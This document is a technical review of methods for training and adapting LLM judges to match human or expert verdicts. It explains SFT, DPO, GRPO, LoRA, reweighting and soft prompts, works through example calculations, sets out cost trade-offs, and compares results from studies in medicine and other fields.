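| Method | What the pair becomes | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The prompt with both answers, and one text to imitate: an explanation that ends in "B" | Makes that text more probable |
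| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | The same prompt with two judgements, one that ends in "B" and one that ends in "A" | Makes the correct judgement more probable relative to the wrong one |
| Reinforcement learning | The same prompt and the correct verdict, "B", which the model does not see | Lets the model write several judgements and makes the successful ones more probable |

Supervised fine-tuning minimises

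L = −log P(j | x)

where x is the judge prompt with the case filled in and j is the text to imitate. If j is just the verdict "B", raising its probability from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the loss from 0.92 to 0.22. If j also contains an explanation, the loss is a sum over all its tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With 150 tokens of explanation and one for the verdict, nearly all the terms in the sum concern the explanation. The model can then reduce its loss a good deal by copying the style of the explanations, without picking the right answer more often.

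DPO contrasts a correct judgement, j⁺, with a wrong one, j⁻:

L = −log σ( β [ log(P(j⁺|x) / P₀(j⁺|x)) − log(P(j⁻|x) / P₀(j⁻|x)) ] )

P₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts to departures from it. At the start, P and P₀ are equal and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the correct judgement and halves that of the wrong one, the loss falls to 0.63 with β at 0.1. The loss would also fall if both judgements became less probable, as long as the probability of the wrong one fell by a larger factor. Yu and colleagues add 0.2 times the supervised loss on the correct judgement, which keeps the model from making both less probable.

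In reinforcement learning, the label serves only to check the model's own attempts. The objective is to maximise the expected reward, E[R], where R might be 1 for the human verdict and 0 for any other. In GRPO, the method that Agrawal and colleagues compared with GEPA, each attempt gets the advantage

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

calculated over all attempts at the same case. If two of eight judgements end in "B", the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two correct judgements get an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six get −0.58, so training makes the correct ones more probable and the others less so. A limit on the size of each update keeps a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the case.

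Reinforcement learning doesn't need text for the model to imitate, and for numerical scores it can give partial credit for a near miss. But it takes much more computing. On eight Nvidia H200 processors, Qian and colleagues needed about two hours for supervised fine-tuning and 22 hours for reinforcement learning.

### Supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO

Yu and colleagues combine two of these methods, one for easy cases and one for difficult ones. They use the pairs that GPT-4o judged correctly in both orders for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to examine both answers step by step by imitating GPT-4o's explanations. They use the pairs that GPT-4o got wrong, or on which its verdict changed with the order, for DPO. The fine-tuned model writes six judgements for each of these pairs, and a program uses the known label to sort them into correct and wrong ones. Difficult pairs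 therefore stay in the training data as long as at least one of the six judgements is correct.

They used about 20,000 examples in each stage, and tested the contribution of each stage on RewardBench.

| Version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Standard chat model, without judge training | 87.0% |
| Raw model + supervised fine-tuning | 87.7% |
| Standard chat model + DPO | 91.8% |
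| Raw model + supervised fine-tuning + DPO | 92.7% |

DPO on the difficult cases accounts for most of the gain. But the difference between 87.0% and 87.7% understates the effect of supervised fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning started from a raw model that had not learned to follow instructions.

The combined result equalled that of a 70-billion-parameter judge trained on 680,000 examples. Doubling the DPO data to 40,000 examples brought no clear improvement. A smaller version with 7 billion parameters reached 88.2%, even though Yu and colleagues trained it on more data (73,000 examples). Careful selection can replace a lot of data, but even 40,000 examples is far more than a team of dietitians could label.

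### Adapting a trained judge with a few hundred labels

JudgePanel is designed for teams with fewer labels. It first trains a general judge on public data and then adapts that judge to a domain.

The general training data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers. Several strong models judge each pair separately. If they disagree, they read one another's reasons and may revise their verdicts. If they still disagree, a final judge decides. In one example, two answers both claim that 20 shirts need 16 hours to dry in the sun because 5 shirts need 4. One panel member prefers the clearer answer. Another points out that the shirts all dry at the same time, so both answers are wrong. The first becomes less confident but keeps its verdict, so the case goes to the final judge, which declares a tie. Qwen3-14B learns to write the whole discussion, so that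 one model can imitate the panel.

Reinforcement learning follows. A correct final verdict receives a reward of 1.0. A wrong one receives partial credit: 0.7 if most panel members were right just before the final decision, 0.5 if most were right at the start, and 0.3 if at least one was. Other rewards depend on the format, whether the discussion changed anyone's mind for the better, and whether it was needed.

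The weights of these rewards change during training. For example, if the reward for correct verdicts averages 0.75 and its target is 0.95, the program raises its weight from 5 to 5.35 at the next update. If a reward has passed its target, the program slowly lowers its weight. Adjusting the weights this way raised accuracy by 1.6 points on RewardBench and 2.6 on RM-Bench, compared with fixed weights.

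To adapt the judge to a new domain, the developers run the panel on labelled cases from that domain, keep 200 to 500 discussions that reached the right verdict, and train on them with LoRA. They chose LoRA to preserve what the judge had already learned. This step takes about five minutes.

| Test | Strongest other judge | JudgePanel | JudgePanel after adaptation | Gain from adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
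| JudgeBench: difficult questions with objective answers | 67.1% | 74.5% | 77.9% | 3.5 points |
| RewardBench: chat, reasoning and safety | 90.5% | 91.3% | 93.3% | 2.0 points |
| RM-Bench: small differences in content | 85.2% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 2.5 points |
| PPE: preferences in many languages | 42.9% | 45.6% | 46.7% | 1.1 points |

These "domains" are benchmarks, not fields like dietetics or law. For some of them, the adaptation data had only a correct answer, so another model wrote the wrong one. Learning to spot a machine-written mistake differs from learning which of two acceptable answers a specialist prefers. The gain was smallest on PPE, the benchmark most directly about preferences. On JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs, 3.5 points amount to about 22 additional correct verdicts.

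Adaptation with 200 examples already helped, and using more than 500 added little. This is encouraging for a small team, but the judge had already learned from 8,500 discussions. The team would also need somewhat more than 200 labels to get 200 examples, because the filter discards the cases that the panel gets wrong.

### What training can damage

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compared four of the first trained judges (JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus) with GPT-4 and examined how the trained judges failed outside their developers' own tests. On its own test, Prometheus had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference scores, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. But its developers had trained it to score single answers, and when Huang and colleagues asked it to choose between two answers from JudgeLM's test, it was right only 25% of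 the time. Having it score each answer separately and comparing the scores raised this to 54%, still far below GPT-4's 84%.

The judges had also learned to favour answers that look good. LLMBar contains pairs in which the answer that fails to follow the instruction looks better, for instance because it is more fluent or longer. On its four deliberately misleading sets, the trained judges picked the right answer between 17% and 47% of the time, which is worse than chance, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. Similarly, if the answers that the dietitians prefer usually open with a friendly sentence, a dietetics judge may learn to reward that sentence.

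Changing the prompt of these judges had little effect. Auto-J was right about 60% of the time on a set of question-and-answer cases with its original general prompt, and about 58% of the time when instructed to look specifically for factual errors. When Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain before giving a verdict, both kept their old output format. A team that changes its rubric therefore cannot correct such a judge by editing its prompt.

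Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned the judges into classifiers for one task. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that cannot write text, on the same data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, compared with JudgeLM's 82.4%, and its verdicts were much closer to those of a fine-tuned language model than to GPT-4's.

They still saw a use for trained judges on familiar cases. In their combined system, the small judge evaluates every case first, and GPT-4 re-evaluates the half on which the small judge is least confident. They measure confidence by comparing how concentrated the small judge's probabilities are before and after training. Across four tests, the combined system raised JudgeLM's average accuracy from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%, at half of GPT-4's cost.

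Later developers started with stronger models and varied the training data much more. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the judge prompt for their training cases, changing the role, the language, the output format and sometimes the criteria. One in five of their training examples was ordinary chat rather than judging. Their judge did about equally well with a short English prompt, a short Chinese one and a detailed Chinese one. A judge can also keep its general abilities in training. Theirs averaged 83.4 across seven tests of general ability, compared with 83.1 for the standard chat model of the same size.

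However, all three prompts asked which answer was better overall. The results therefore show only that the judge can handle new wording, which is easier than applying a new standard. Only about 5% of the rewritten training prompts replaced the criteria completely, and even those kept the same label, so training did little to teach the model that different criteria can lead to different verdicts.

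A more direct test is to reverse a criterion and check whether the verdict changes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model rewrote the rubrics for 1,000 medical conversations so that each required the opposite. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases when Gemma had written the answers and 32.2% when LLaMA had. Some rewritten rubrics may not have been exact opposites, but that can hardly explain such low figures. A developer needs to run this test both before and after training to tell whether training caused a low result.

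Narrow generalisation has not disappeared either. Skywork-Critic, a trained judge with 70 billion parameters, scored 90.5% on RewardBench in the tests by Qian and colleagues, but on JudgeBench an untrained judge of the same size did slightly better. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) compared new answers to questions from the training data with new answers to new questions, and nearly all the judges were less accurate on the new questions. A held-out set that reuses training questions will therefore overstate how well the judge works. (Trained judges also age as the models they grade improve, which is a separate problem.)

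### Self-consistency

Training can make a judge more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often judges contradict themselves, without using any human labels. Each of 650 questions had six answers, and every judge compared all 15 pairs in both orders. In the difficult version, one model wrote all six answers, so they were of similar quality. The table shows how often a judge's two verdicts on a pair from the difficult version contradicted each other.

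| Trained judge | Starting model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | 68.7% | 49.0% |
| JudgeLRM 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | 68.7% | 75.7% |
| M-Prometheus 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 81.5% | 52.8% |
| JudgeLRM 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 81.5% | 64.3% |
| Prometheus 7B, version 2 | Mistral 7B | 76.5% | 59.2% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 44.0% |

Five of the six judges became more consistent. Feng and colleagues suspect that the sixth, JudgeLRM 3B, became less consistent because it picked up biases from its training data, which may have affected the larger version less. Even the improved judges were inconsistent more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large model used without fine-tuning, which was inconsistent on 25.0% of pairs. In a smaller study with 20 graduate-level annotators, where different people saw the two orders, the judgements conflicted on 33.2%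 of pairs.

These results are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues, because a judge can be consistently wrong. For example, one that always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent on answers of different lengths. Among 13 untrained models, the more consistent ones also made fewer errors against known preferences, but a trained judge may have become consistent by learning a shortcut. Consistency is worth checking because the check needs no labels, but human labels are needed to tell whether the judge applies the experts' standard.

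### When training repays its cost

A prompted large model costs little to set up and more per verdict, while a trained small model is the reverse. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, put an LLM verdict at $0.01 or less, compared with $5 for a human judgement. Suppose a prompted large model costs $0.01 per verdict, a trained small one costs $0.0005, and labels and training together cost $8,000. Each verdict from the small model saves $0.0095, so training pays for itself after

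$8,000 / ($0.01 − $0.0005) ≈ 842,000 verdicts

A team that needs 1,000 verdicts a day would take more than two years to reach that point, and would probably have to retrain the judge before then. The result also depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Verdicts needed to break even |
|---|---|
| As above | 842,000 |
| $3,000 of the labels would be needed anyway to test a prompted judge | 526,000 |
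| The large model costs $0.002 per verdict | 5.3 million |
| The rubric changes and the team pays the $8,000 three times | 2.5 million |

The price of $0.002 per verdict is realistic, since *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7,000 verdicts from GPT-5 cost about $15. Running each case several times to average out random variation multiplies the cost per case for both models, so the team breaks even after fewer cases.

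The calculation also assumes that both judges are equally accurate. The small judge saves $0.95 per 100 verdicts, so if it makes 2.5 more errors in those 100, switching is worthwhile only when each extra error costs the team less than $0.38. An error that only adds noise to a ranking of models may cost less than that, but one that lets bad medical advice through will cost far more.

Another option is to search for a cheaper prompted judge. Salinas and colleagues estimate that their search through 4,480 combinations of prompt, open model and settings cost about $2,000. Some teams will train a judge even if it never saves money, because they cannot send their data to an outside company or because, as Wolfe notes, a vendor can change its model without warning.

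### Training a small judge on a large judge's verdicts

A team can also combine prompt refinement with fine-tuning. It refines a large model's prompt using a modest number of human labels, has that model judge many thousands of unlabelled cases, and trains a small model on the verdicts. The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. People label only the cases used to refine the prompt and those used to test both judges.

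*SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn does this for its search results, which its judges grade from 0 to 4. Product experts labelled a few hundred examples. Over four rounds, the team clarified the rubric, corrected some labels, and raised the weighted kappa between OpenAI's o3 and the experts from 0.67 to 0.77. o3 then graded 312,000 search results, and the team used those grades to train an 8-billion-parameter model that costs 92 times less to run.

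The team began with LoRA but found that training all the weights gave more stable agreement. Full fine-tuning is less likely to fit accidental patterns in hundreds of thousands of examples than in the few hundred that JudgePanel uses for adaptation.

Chang and colleagues used the same approach to check whether AI-written instructions, such as a recipe or a legal procedure, contain a mistake that would stop the reader from reaching the goal. They trained Qwen3 8B on 73,000 verdicts from GPT-5.

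| Agreement | LinkedIn people search (kappa) | LinkedIn job search (kappa) | How-to instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 0.83 | 0.78 | 84.7–88.5% |
| Large judge with people | 0.77 | 0.76 | 83.0% |
| Small judge with people | 0.73 | 0.72 | 80.5% |
| Small judge with large judge | 0.81 | not given | 90.5% |

In all three cases, the small judge lost only a little agreement with people. The LinkedIn figures may be somewhat too high, because the team measured agreement on the same few hundred examples it had used to refine the rubric. One of the four gains also came from correcting labels that differed from the judge's, which can bias the reference labels towards the judge.

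The small judge inherits most of GPT-5's mistakes. Chang and colleagues tested both on 200 cases with a yes-or-no verdict, so the overlap in their errors can be calculated from the reported percentages. GPT-5 was wrong on 34 cases and the small judge on 39. They disagreed on only 19 cases, of which GPT-5 got 12 right and the small judge 7. The small judge therefore repeated 27 of GPT-5's 34 errors and made 12 others.

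*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a student also inherits its teacher's preference for longer answers and for certain positions. If the teacher favours its own outputs, the student will favour them too. More verdicts from the same teacher cannot correct these errors, because they repeat them. Le and colleagues treat the teacher's agreement with people as the practical limit for the student, so the teacher's prompt is worth refining as far as possible before the teacher labels anything.

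High agreement between the two judges can hide the problem, so the final test has to use human labels, which are much more expensive. Chang and colleagues paid $3,600 to have three people label 200 cases, while 73,000 verdicts from GPT-5 would cost about $160 at the price they give. When the rubric changes, a team can relabel its training data cheaply, but it needs its experts again to check whether the new judge is right.

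## Prompts and fine-tuning compared on the same labels

The gains in the previous sections came from different models, labels and tests, so they do not show whether refining a prompt works better than fine-tuning. Finding out requires testing both on the same judge.

### Conditions of a fair comparison

A fair comparison keeps four things equal: the base model, the labels, the test cases and the effort spent on tuning.

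A difference in base model can outweigh a difference in method. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with a refined rubric and without fine-tuning averaged 89.4 on a group of benchmarks, 5.1 points above Skywork-Reward-V2, the best open model trained to score answers. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the average fell to 82.6, which is 1.7 points below Skywork-Reward-V2.

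Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, compared judges with the same base model, Qwen3 8B, but different labels. In their method, a language model proposes a criterion to explain a recorded preference, checks whether a judge with that criterion makes the same choice, and revises it if not. A program then selects criteria that overlap as little as possible. With criteria from only 70 labelled pairs, the judge scored 80.9% on the benchmark RewardBench 2, while a Skywork model trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%. The comparison does not show how a model trained on the same 70 pairs would have scored, and those pairs may have suited the test better than Skywork's did.

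The number of labels also matters. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) compares how well small trained models and prompted LLMs judge whether a document is relevant to a search. The prompts contained at most eight examples from the larger set used to train the small models, because more would have cost too much for the benefit.

Equal tuning effort is the hardest condition to meet. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers and a Claude agent revised a judge prompt about 50 times and raised its kappa with human reviewers from 0.37 to 0.55. Comparing their first draft with a carefully trained model would have unfairly favoured fine-tuning, just as a poorly configured training run can unfairly favour prompting. The researchers also found that kappa could vary by about 0.13 between runs of the same prompt, so the better method may score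 lower if each is run only once.

Finally, the task has to be judging, which rules out the comparison of GEPA and reinforcement learning by Agrawal and colleagues.

### Three methods on 17 sources of labels

JudgeProfile meets more of these conditions. Cao and colleagues, from Meta and three universities, collected pairs of answers from 17 public sources, including votes on chat answers, benchmarks with known correct answers, and preferences between summaries. Without ties, they had 35,156 labelled pairs for training and 11,765 for testing. They used three methods to adapt four judges to each source separately.

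Rubric prompting added six criteria to the prompt, chosen from 87 attributes because they had the largest weights in predicting the labels. Fine-tuning used LoRA, either on 256 labels per source (4,352 in all) or on every training pair. Reweighting kept the judge's verdicts on the attributes and learned only how much each should count. The table shows how often each judge chose the answer labelled as preferred.

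| Judge | Unadapted | Rubric prompting | LoRA, 256 labels per source | LoRA, all labels | Reweighting, 256 labels per source | Reweighting, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 63.79% | 66.83% | 65.70% | 72.94% | 67.78% | 69.49% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66.74% | 68.14% | 66.43% | 73.50% | 70.80% | 71.58% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 70.79% | 73.33% | 70.96% | 75.65% | 72.46% | 74.29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.91% | 68.07% | 64.81% | 68.48% | 70.16% | 72.04% |

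Rubric prompting beat LoRA trained on 256 labels per source on all four judges, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. However, Cao and colleagues chose the rubric's six attributes using all 35,156 training labels, eight times as many as LoRA was trained on. They did not test a rubric built from 256 labels per source, although choosing six attributes may not require all 35,156.

When LoRA also had all the labels, it beat the rubric on every judge. It led by 6.1 and 5.4 points on the two smaller Qwen models and by 2.3 on the largest. On Llama 4 Scout it led by only 0.4 points, or 48 verdicts out of 11,765. If the rubric and LoRA versions of Scout disagreed on even one pair in ten, a lead this small could easily be due to chance.

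Nobody refined the rubrics in rounds by reading the judges' errors, so these results show how well a first draft based on good statistics works. Refinement might have closed the gap on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Closing it on the smaller models would have taken a larger gain than even Auto-Prompt Ensemble achieved, which was 3.2 points of agreement on new pairs.

The comparison may also understate how well LoRA can work. Cao and colleagues ran it once for each combination of judge and number of labels, and their appendix on adaptation does not list the learning rate, the size of the added matrices or the number of passes over the data. The Llama results suggest that the settings did not suit every model. Even with all the labels, LoRA improved the Llama judge by 1.6 points, while reweighting improved it by 5.1.

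Of the test pairs, 7,712 had labels from people, 1,250 from AI systems and 2,803 from benchmarks. About a third of the pairs behind each figure in the table therefore test something other than agreement with people. The training and test questions may also overlap. MT-Bench supplied 4,000 pairs but has only 80 questions, so unless the split kept each question's pairs together, most of the MT-Bench questions in the test set also appeared in training.

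### Why reweighting needs few labels

Cao and colleagues explain these results by the pattern described earlier: judges mostly agree on single attributes but weigh them differently.

When two judges had clear verdicts on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when at least one attribute verdict conflicted. Attribute weights fitted to each judge's choices were nearly the same across different halves of that judge's data (a reliability of 0.91 or more), but the weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.61. For example, correctness counted for less than following instructions in Gemma 4 31B, and for less than empathy in Gemma 3 27B.

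Agreement on attributes depends partly on which verdicts are counted. Cao and colleagues ran each comparison with the answers in both orders and dropped any verdict that changed or named neither answer. This left each of the 19 judges in their main analysis with verdicts on only 27–64% of the attribute comparisons. When they used a single order, attribute agreement between judges that picked different winners fell from 85.9% to 69.5%. When they counted "no clear verdict" as a third category, the judges agreed slightly less on attributes (a kappa of 0.425) than on the overall winner (0.491). Judges thus tend to agree on the direction of a clear difference but often disagree on whether a clear difference exists.

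Reweighting uses the formula given earlier, P(A wins) = σ(b + w·d). If the judge has no consistent verdict on an attribute, that attribute counts as 0 in d.

To see how labels change the weights, suppose a judge of dietary advice starts with a weight of 0.5 for brevity and 1.2 for detail, with b at zero. Answer A is briefer and answer B is more detailed, so the sum is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 and A wins with a probability of 0.33. The dietitian prefers A. A training step adds 0.5 × (1 − 0.33) × d to the weights, where 0.5 is the step size. Brevity rises to 0.83 and detail falls to 0.87, which brings the probability to 0.49. A second label of the same kind moves the weights to 1.09 and 0.61 and the probability to 0.62, so the judge now picks A. (In practice, a program fits all the labels together.)

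A preference label records only which answer won. LoRA can fit that label by changing how the judge assesses attributes, how it weighs them, or something irrelevant, such as its response to a common opening phrase. Reweighting can change only 87 weights and a constant, which Cao and colleagues suggest is why it does better with few labels. With 32 labels per source, it beat LoRA with 256 on three of the four judges, although two judges ended up slightly worse than before adaptation.

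With all the labels, LoRA overtook reweighting on the three Qwen judges by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Fixed weights therefore miss some of the information in the labels. A dietitian might want more detail in an answer about an allergy than in one about snacks, and a single weight for detail cannot represent that difference.

Using the same six attributes in a formula instead of a prompt can also change the results. When Cao and colleagues limited reweighting to the six attributes in the rubric, it beat rubric prompting by 1.8 to 2.8 points on three judges and matched it on Qwen3.5 27B. However, reweighting takes 12 calls per pair, while rubric prompting takes one.

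Across all 21 judges, reweighting raised the average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. Some of that gain has little to do with applying a subtle standard. The study used only the RM-Bench pairs in which a plain correct answer competes with an elaborate wrong one, so always picking the shorter answer would be right about 96% of the time. Without RM-Bench, the average gain falls from 5.5 to 4.0 points.

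A weak starting point can also inflate the gains. On summaries, the unadapted Qwen3.5 4B judge matched the label 33.7% of the time, well below chance, possibly because replies without a readable verdict counted as errors. Reweighting raised this to 61.1%, and that increase accounts for 2.3 of the 5.7 points the judge gained over the whole test set. Fine-tuning and rubric prompting may have fixed the same problem.

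Reweighting can make a judge less accurate when the task is to find the correct answer. On JudgeBench, Kimi K3 was right 93.5% of the time on its own and 80.5% after reweighting. A strong model can often work out the answer itself, and a weighted sum of qualities is a poor substitute for that reasoning.

### An optimised prompt against LoRA

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to get an LLM judge to score answers to clinical cases as physicians had: fine-tuning with LoRA, refining the prompt in rounds with GEPA, and including five scored examples in the prompt. All three used the same base model, Qwen3 32B, and the same physician-scored training cases. A score counted as correct if it differed from the physicians' by at most one point on a scale from 0 to 5, or by at most 10% of the maximum on other scales.

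| Task | Untrained judge | Judge after LoRA | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses for published hospital cases | 82% | 92% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, on a 19-point rubric | 46% | 61% | 67% |
| Decisions about managing patients | 72% | 80% | 95% |
| Consultation notes | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Diagnoses in an emergency department | 87% | 91% | 88% |

LoRA improved agreement on all five tasks, although it trained on only 2 to 46 cases per task. For diagnostic reasoning, the training data was 93 scored answers to two cases. Neither prompting method improved the judge consistently. The five examples lowered agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%, and GEPA lowered it on patient management from 72% to 63%.

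Buckley and colleagues gave GEPA only two training cases for patient management, one for revising the prompt and one for choosing the best version. Each case has its own questions, and each question has its own rubric, so a rule that helped on one case could easily be wrong for another. GEPA also tried at most 15 prompts per task. A physician reading the disagreements might have recognised which rules would apply more widely, but the study did not include a prompt refined by hand.

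LoRA also needed carefully chosen settings. With one pass over the training data, it averaged 71% agreement on patient management and 75% on consultation notes, slightly below the untrained judge. The final version used three passes and repeated answers from the rarer score ranges to make the balance of low, middle and high scores more even. It averaged 79% on both tasks over three runs. Three passes without the repetition gave nearly the same agreement on the notes, 77%, but a weighted kappa of 0.51 instead of 0.72, because the judge gave the most common scores too often.

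The choice of measure also affects how good the LoRA judge looks. On emergency diagnoses, agreement within one point rose from 87% to 91% while weighted kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60.

LoRA therefore worked here with fewer labels than the 256 per source that barely helped or did harm in JudgeProfile. The type of label probably explains part of the difference. A physician's score shows where an answer belongs on a scale, so a few dozen scores can show that a judge is too strict. A preference between two answers carries less information. Many of the preferences in JudgeProfile also came from large groups of people with different tastes, while Buckley and colleagues used scores from 11 physicians who applied published rubrics.

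### Trained vectors against a longer prompt

A small correction may be enough if much of a judge's error comes from how it uses the scale. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* using soft prompts, which are trained vectors placed before a model's input. Their data came from FairBotBench, a set of conversations between customers and shopping chatbots. Three people had rated each chatbot reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. They used 9,615 replies for training and 1,941 for testing.

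They trained a separate soft prompt of 32 vectors for each of the three qualities and each of four models: Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 and 9 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. Training minimised

L(P) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | P, x, y₍<ₜ₎)

where P is the set of vectors, x is the text of the rubric and the case, and y is the rounded average human score followed by an end marker. The sum runs over the tokens of y, and y₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before the current one. If the human score is 4 and training raises the probability of "4" from 0.2 to 0.6, that token's part of the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.51. Only P changes. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers each, that means 131,072 trained numbers in a model of 8 billion.

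Janusko and colleagues compared three versions of each judge: one with a short rubric, one with the full guideline the human annotators had used, and one with the short rubric plus the trained vectors. They measured agreement with the human scores using Krippendorff's alpha.

On toxicity, replacing the short rubric with the guideline raised alpha from −0.40 to 0.76 for Qwen 3.5 9B and from −0.54 to 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B, without any training. The short rubric asks the judge to "assess the toxicity" from 1 to 5 but defines 5 as non-toxic, so a judge that gives a polite reply a low score has reversed the scale. Reversing the Llama judge's short-rubric scores raised alpha from −0.54 to 0.39, which confirms that the reversed scale was part of the problem. The guideline states near the beginning that 1 is the worst rating and 5 the best, but it also differs from the short rubric in other ways,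 so the experiment does not show how much that line contributed.

The longer text was less reliable on the other two qualities. It improved some judges on bias and personalisation but made others worse.

The trained vectors beat the short rubric in all 12 combinations of model and quality, and they also beat the guideline. On toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B averaged an alpha of 0.75 with the vectors and 0.64 with the guideline. For the smallest Qwen model, the vectors raised alpha from −0.76 with the short rubric to 0.75 on bias, and from −0.75 to 0.74 on toxicity. Across all the judges, the average error fell from 0.89–2.64 points to 0.35–0.82.

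A badly miscalibrated judge can improve for trivial reasons, so Janusko and colleagues also tested untrained random vectors. These sometimes helped, probably by disrupting the judge's tendency to give nearly every reply the same score. Trained vectors did better in nearly all cases. The main exception was Llama 3.2 1B on bias when training began from random values.

With the trained vectors, Qwen 3.5 9B's alpha was 0.03 to 0.08 higher when it was given the case alone than when the rubric was included. This small gain may have arisen because the program in this test chose the most probable of the five digits instead of letting the model write freely. Llama 3.1 8B still depended on the rubric, and its alpha on toxicity fell from 0.75 to 0.58 without it.

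With trained vectors, Qwen 3.5 9B also agreed with the annotators more closely than two hosted OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three qualities. Llama 3.1 8B was clearly better than the hosted models on personalisation and about level with GPT-5.6 Terra on bias and toxicity. But the hosted models had only the short rubric. They might also have improved with the guideline, since it helped the smaller models so much on toxicity.

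Janusko and colleagues tested whether the vectors worked beyond the dataset they were trained on by running the toxicity judges on 940 texts from ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about groups of people. With the short rubric, three of the four judges had a negative alpha. The trained vectors raised alpha for all four, to 0.62 for the best, Qwen 3.5 9B, and 0.41 for Llama 3.1 8B, but the two smallest models remained weak. The vectors therefore helped with more than shopping conversations. Part of the improvement may have come just from correcting the direction of the scale. The guideline might have corrected that too, but this test did not include it.

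The study is a fair test of whether vectors add anything to the short rubric, but it compares training with prompt refinement less fairly, because Janusko and colleagues trained the vectors on 9,615 labelled replies and did not use those labels to improve the guideline. For the main comparison, they also used the test results to choose the better of two starting points for the vectors. In repeated runs, this choice hardly affected Qwen 3.5 9B but affected the smaller Llama model more. Janusko and colleagues did not try LoRA. Kleinkop et al. (2026) also optimise prompts on FairBotBench in *PromptOps*, but they use different samples and targets, so the errors reported in the two papers are not comparable.

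### Standards that are hard to write down

A prompt, however well refined, can contain only criteria that a person or program has put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much such criteria leave out. They collected texts that people had accepted, voted for or given prizes to, including research papers, short stories and code changes, and set up 42 prediction tasks.

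For each task, several programs searched labelled examples for criteria that predicted people's choices. An LLM judge scored every text on these criteria, and a trained model combined the scores into a prediction. For comparison, Spangher and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a Llama 3.1 8B model on the same labels. This model could also read the texts themselves.

The accuracy measure is AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen rejected one. Random guessing gives 0.5. For votes on short stories, increasing the number of written criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and finding still more criteria was estimated to raise it to only 0.668. The fine-tuned model reached 0.79, or about 0.73 after correction for features unrelated to quality.

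When the fine-tuned model and the written criteria picked different research papers as the most likely to attract citations, the model was right 4.4 times as often. For accepted answers to mathematics questions, the ratio was only 1.4.

Optimising the prompts for all the criteria added at most 0.05 to the AUC, which did not close the gap. However, the optimiser rewarded prompts for measuring each criterion consistently. Unlike GEPA or a person reading disagreements, it did not check the prompts against people's preferences.

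The gap also varied by field and by who had made the choice. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, written criteria generally captured at least 85% of what the fine-tuned model could predict, although some tasks fell below that. In humour, fiction and peer review, they captured 61–85%. For stories that editors had selected for best-of lists, written criteria did as well as the fine-tuned model, but for stories rated by crowds they captured only 57% of what it could predict.

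This is indirect evidence about LLM judges, because people wrote most of the texts and many of the tasks had thousands of labels. But it suggests that a team can perhaps describe the standard of a few responsible experts more fully than the taste of a large group of users. When much of a standard is hard to put into words, fine-tuning has more to add, provided the team has enough labels.

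## Results in expert fields such as medicine, law and translation

Specialists usually apply a clearer standard than a crowd of users, but they provide far fewer labels. Most studies in these fields compare prompts, and few compare a refined prompt with a fine-tuned judge on the same labels.

In some of these studies, the model classifies text that people wrote rather than judging AI outputs. It decides whether a document fits a search query, or whether a sentence in a court decision contains a certain kind of argument. These studies are only indirect evidence about LLM judges, but they do show how much a program can improve on an expert's prompt.

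### Direct comparisons with fine-tuning

The clearest comparison comes from medicine, where Buckley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a judge with LoRA brought its scores closer to physicians' scores more reliably than refining its prompt with GEPA or giving it scored examples. They used one base model and very few training cases, so the ranking could change with another model or more cases.

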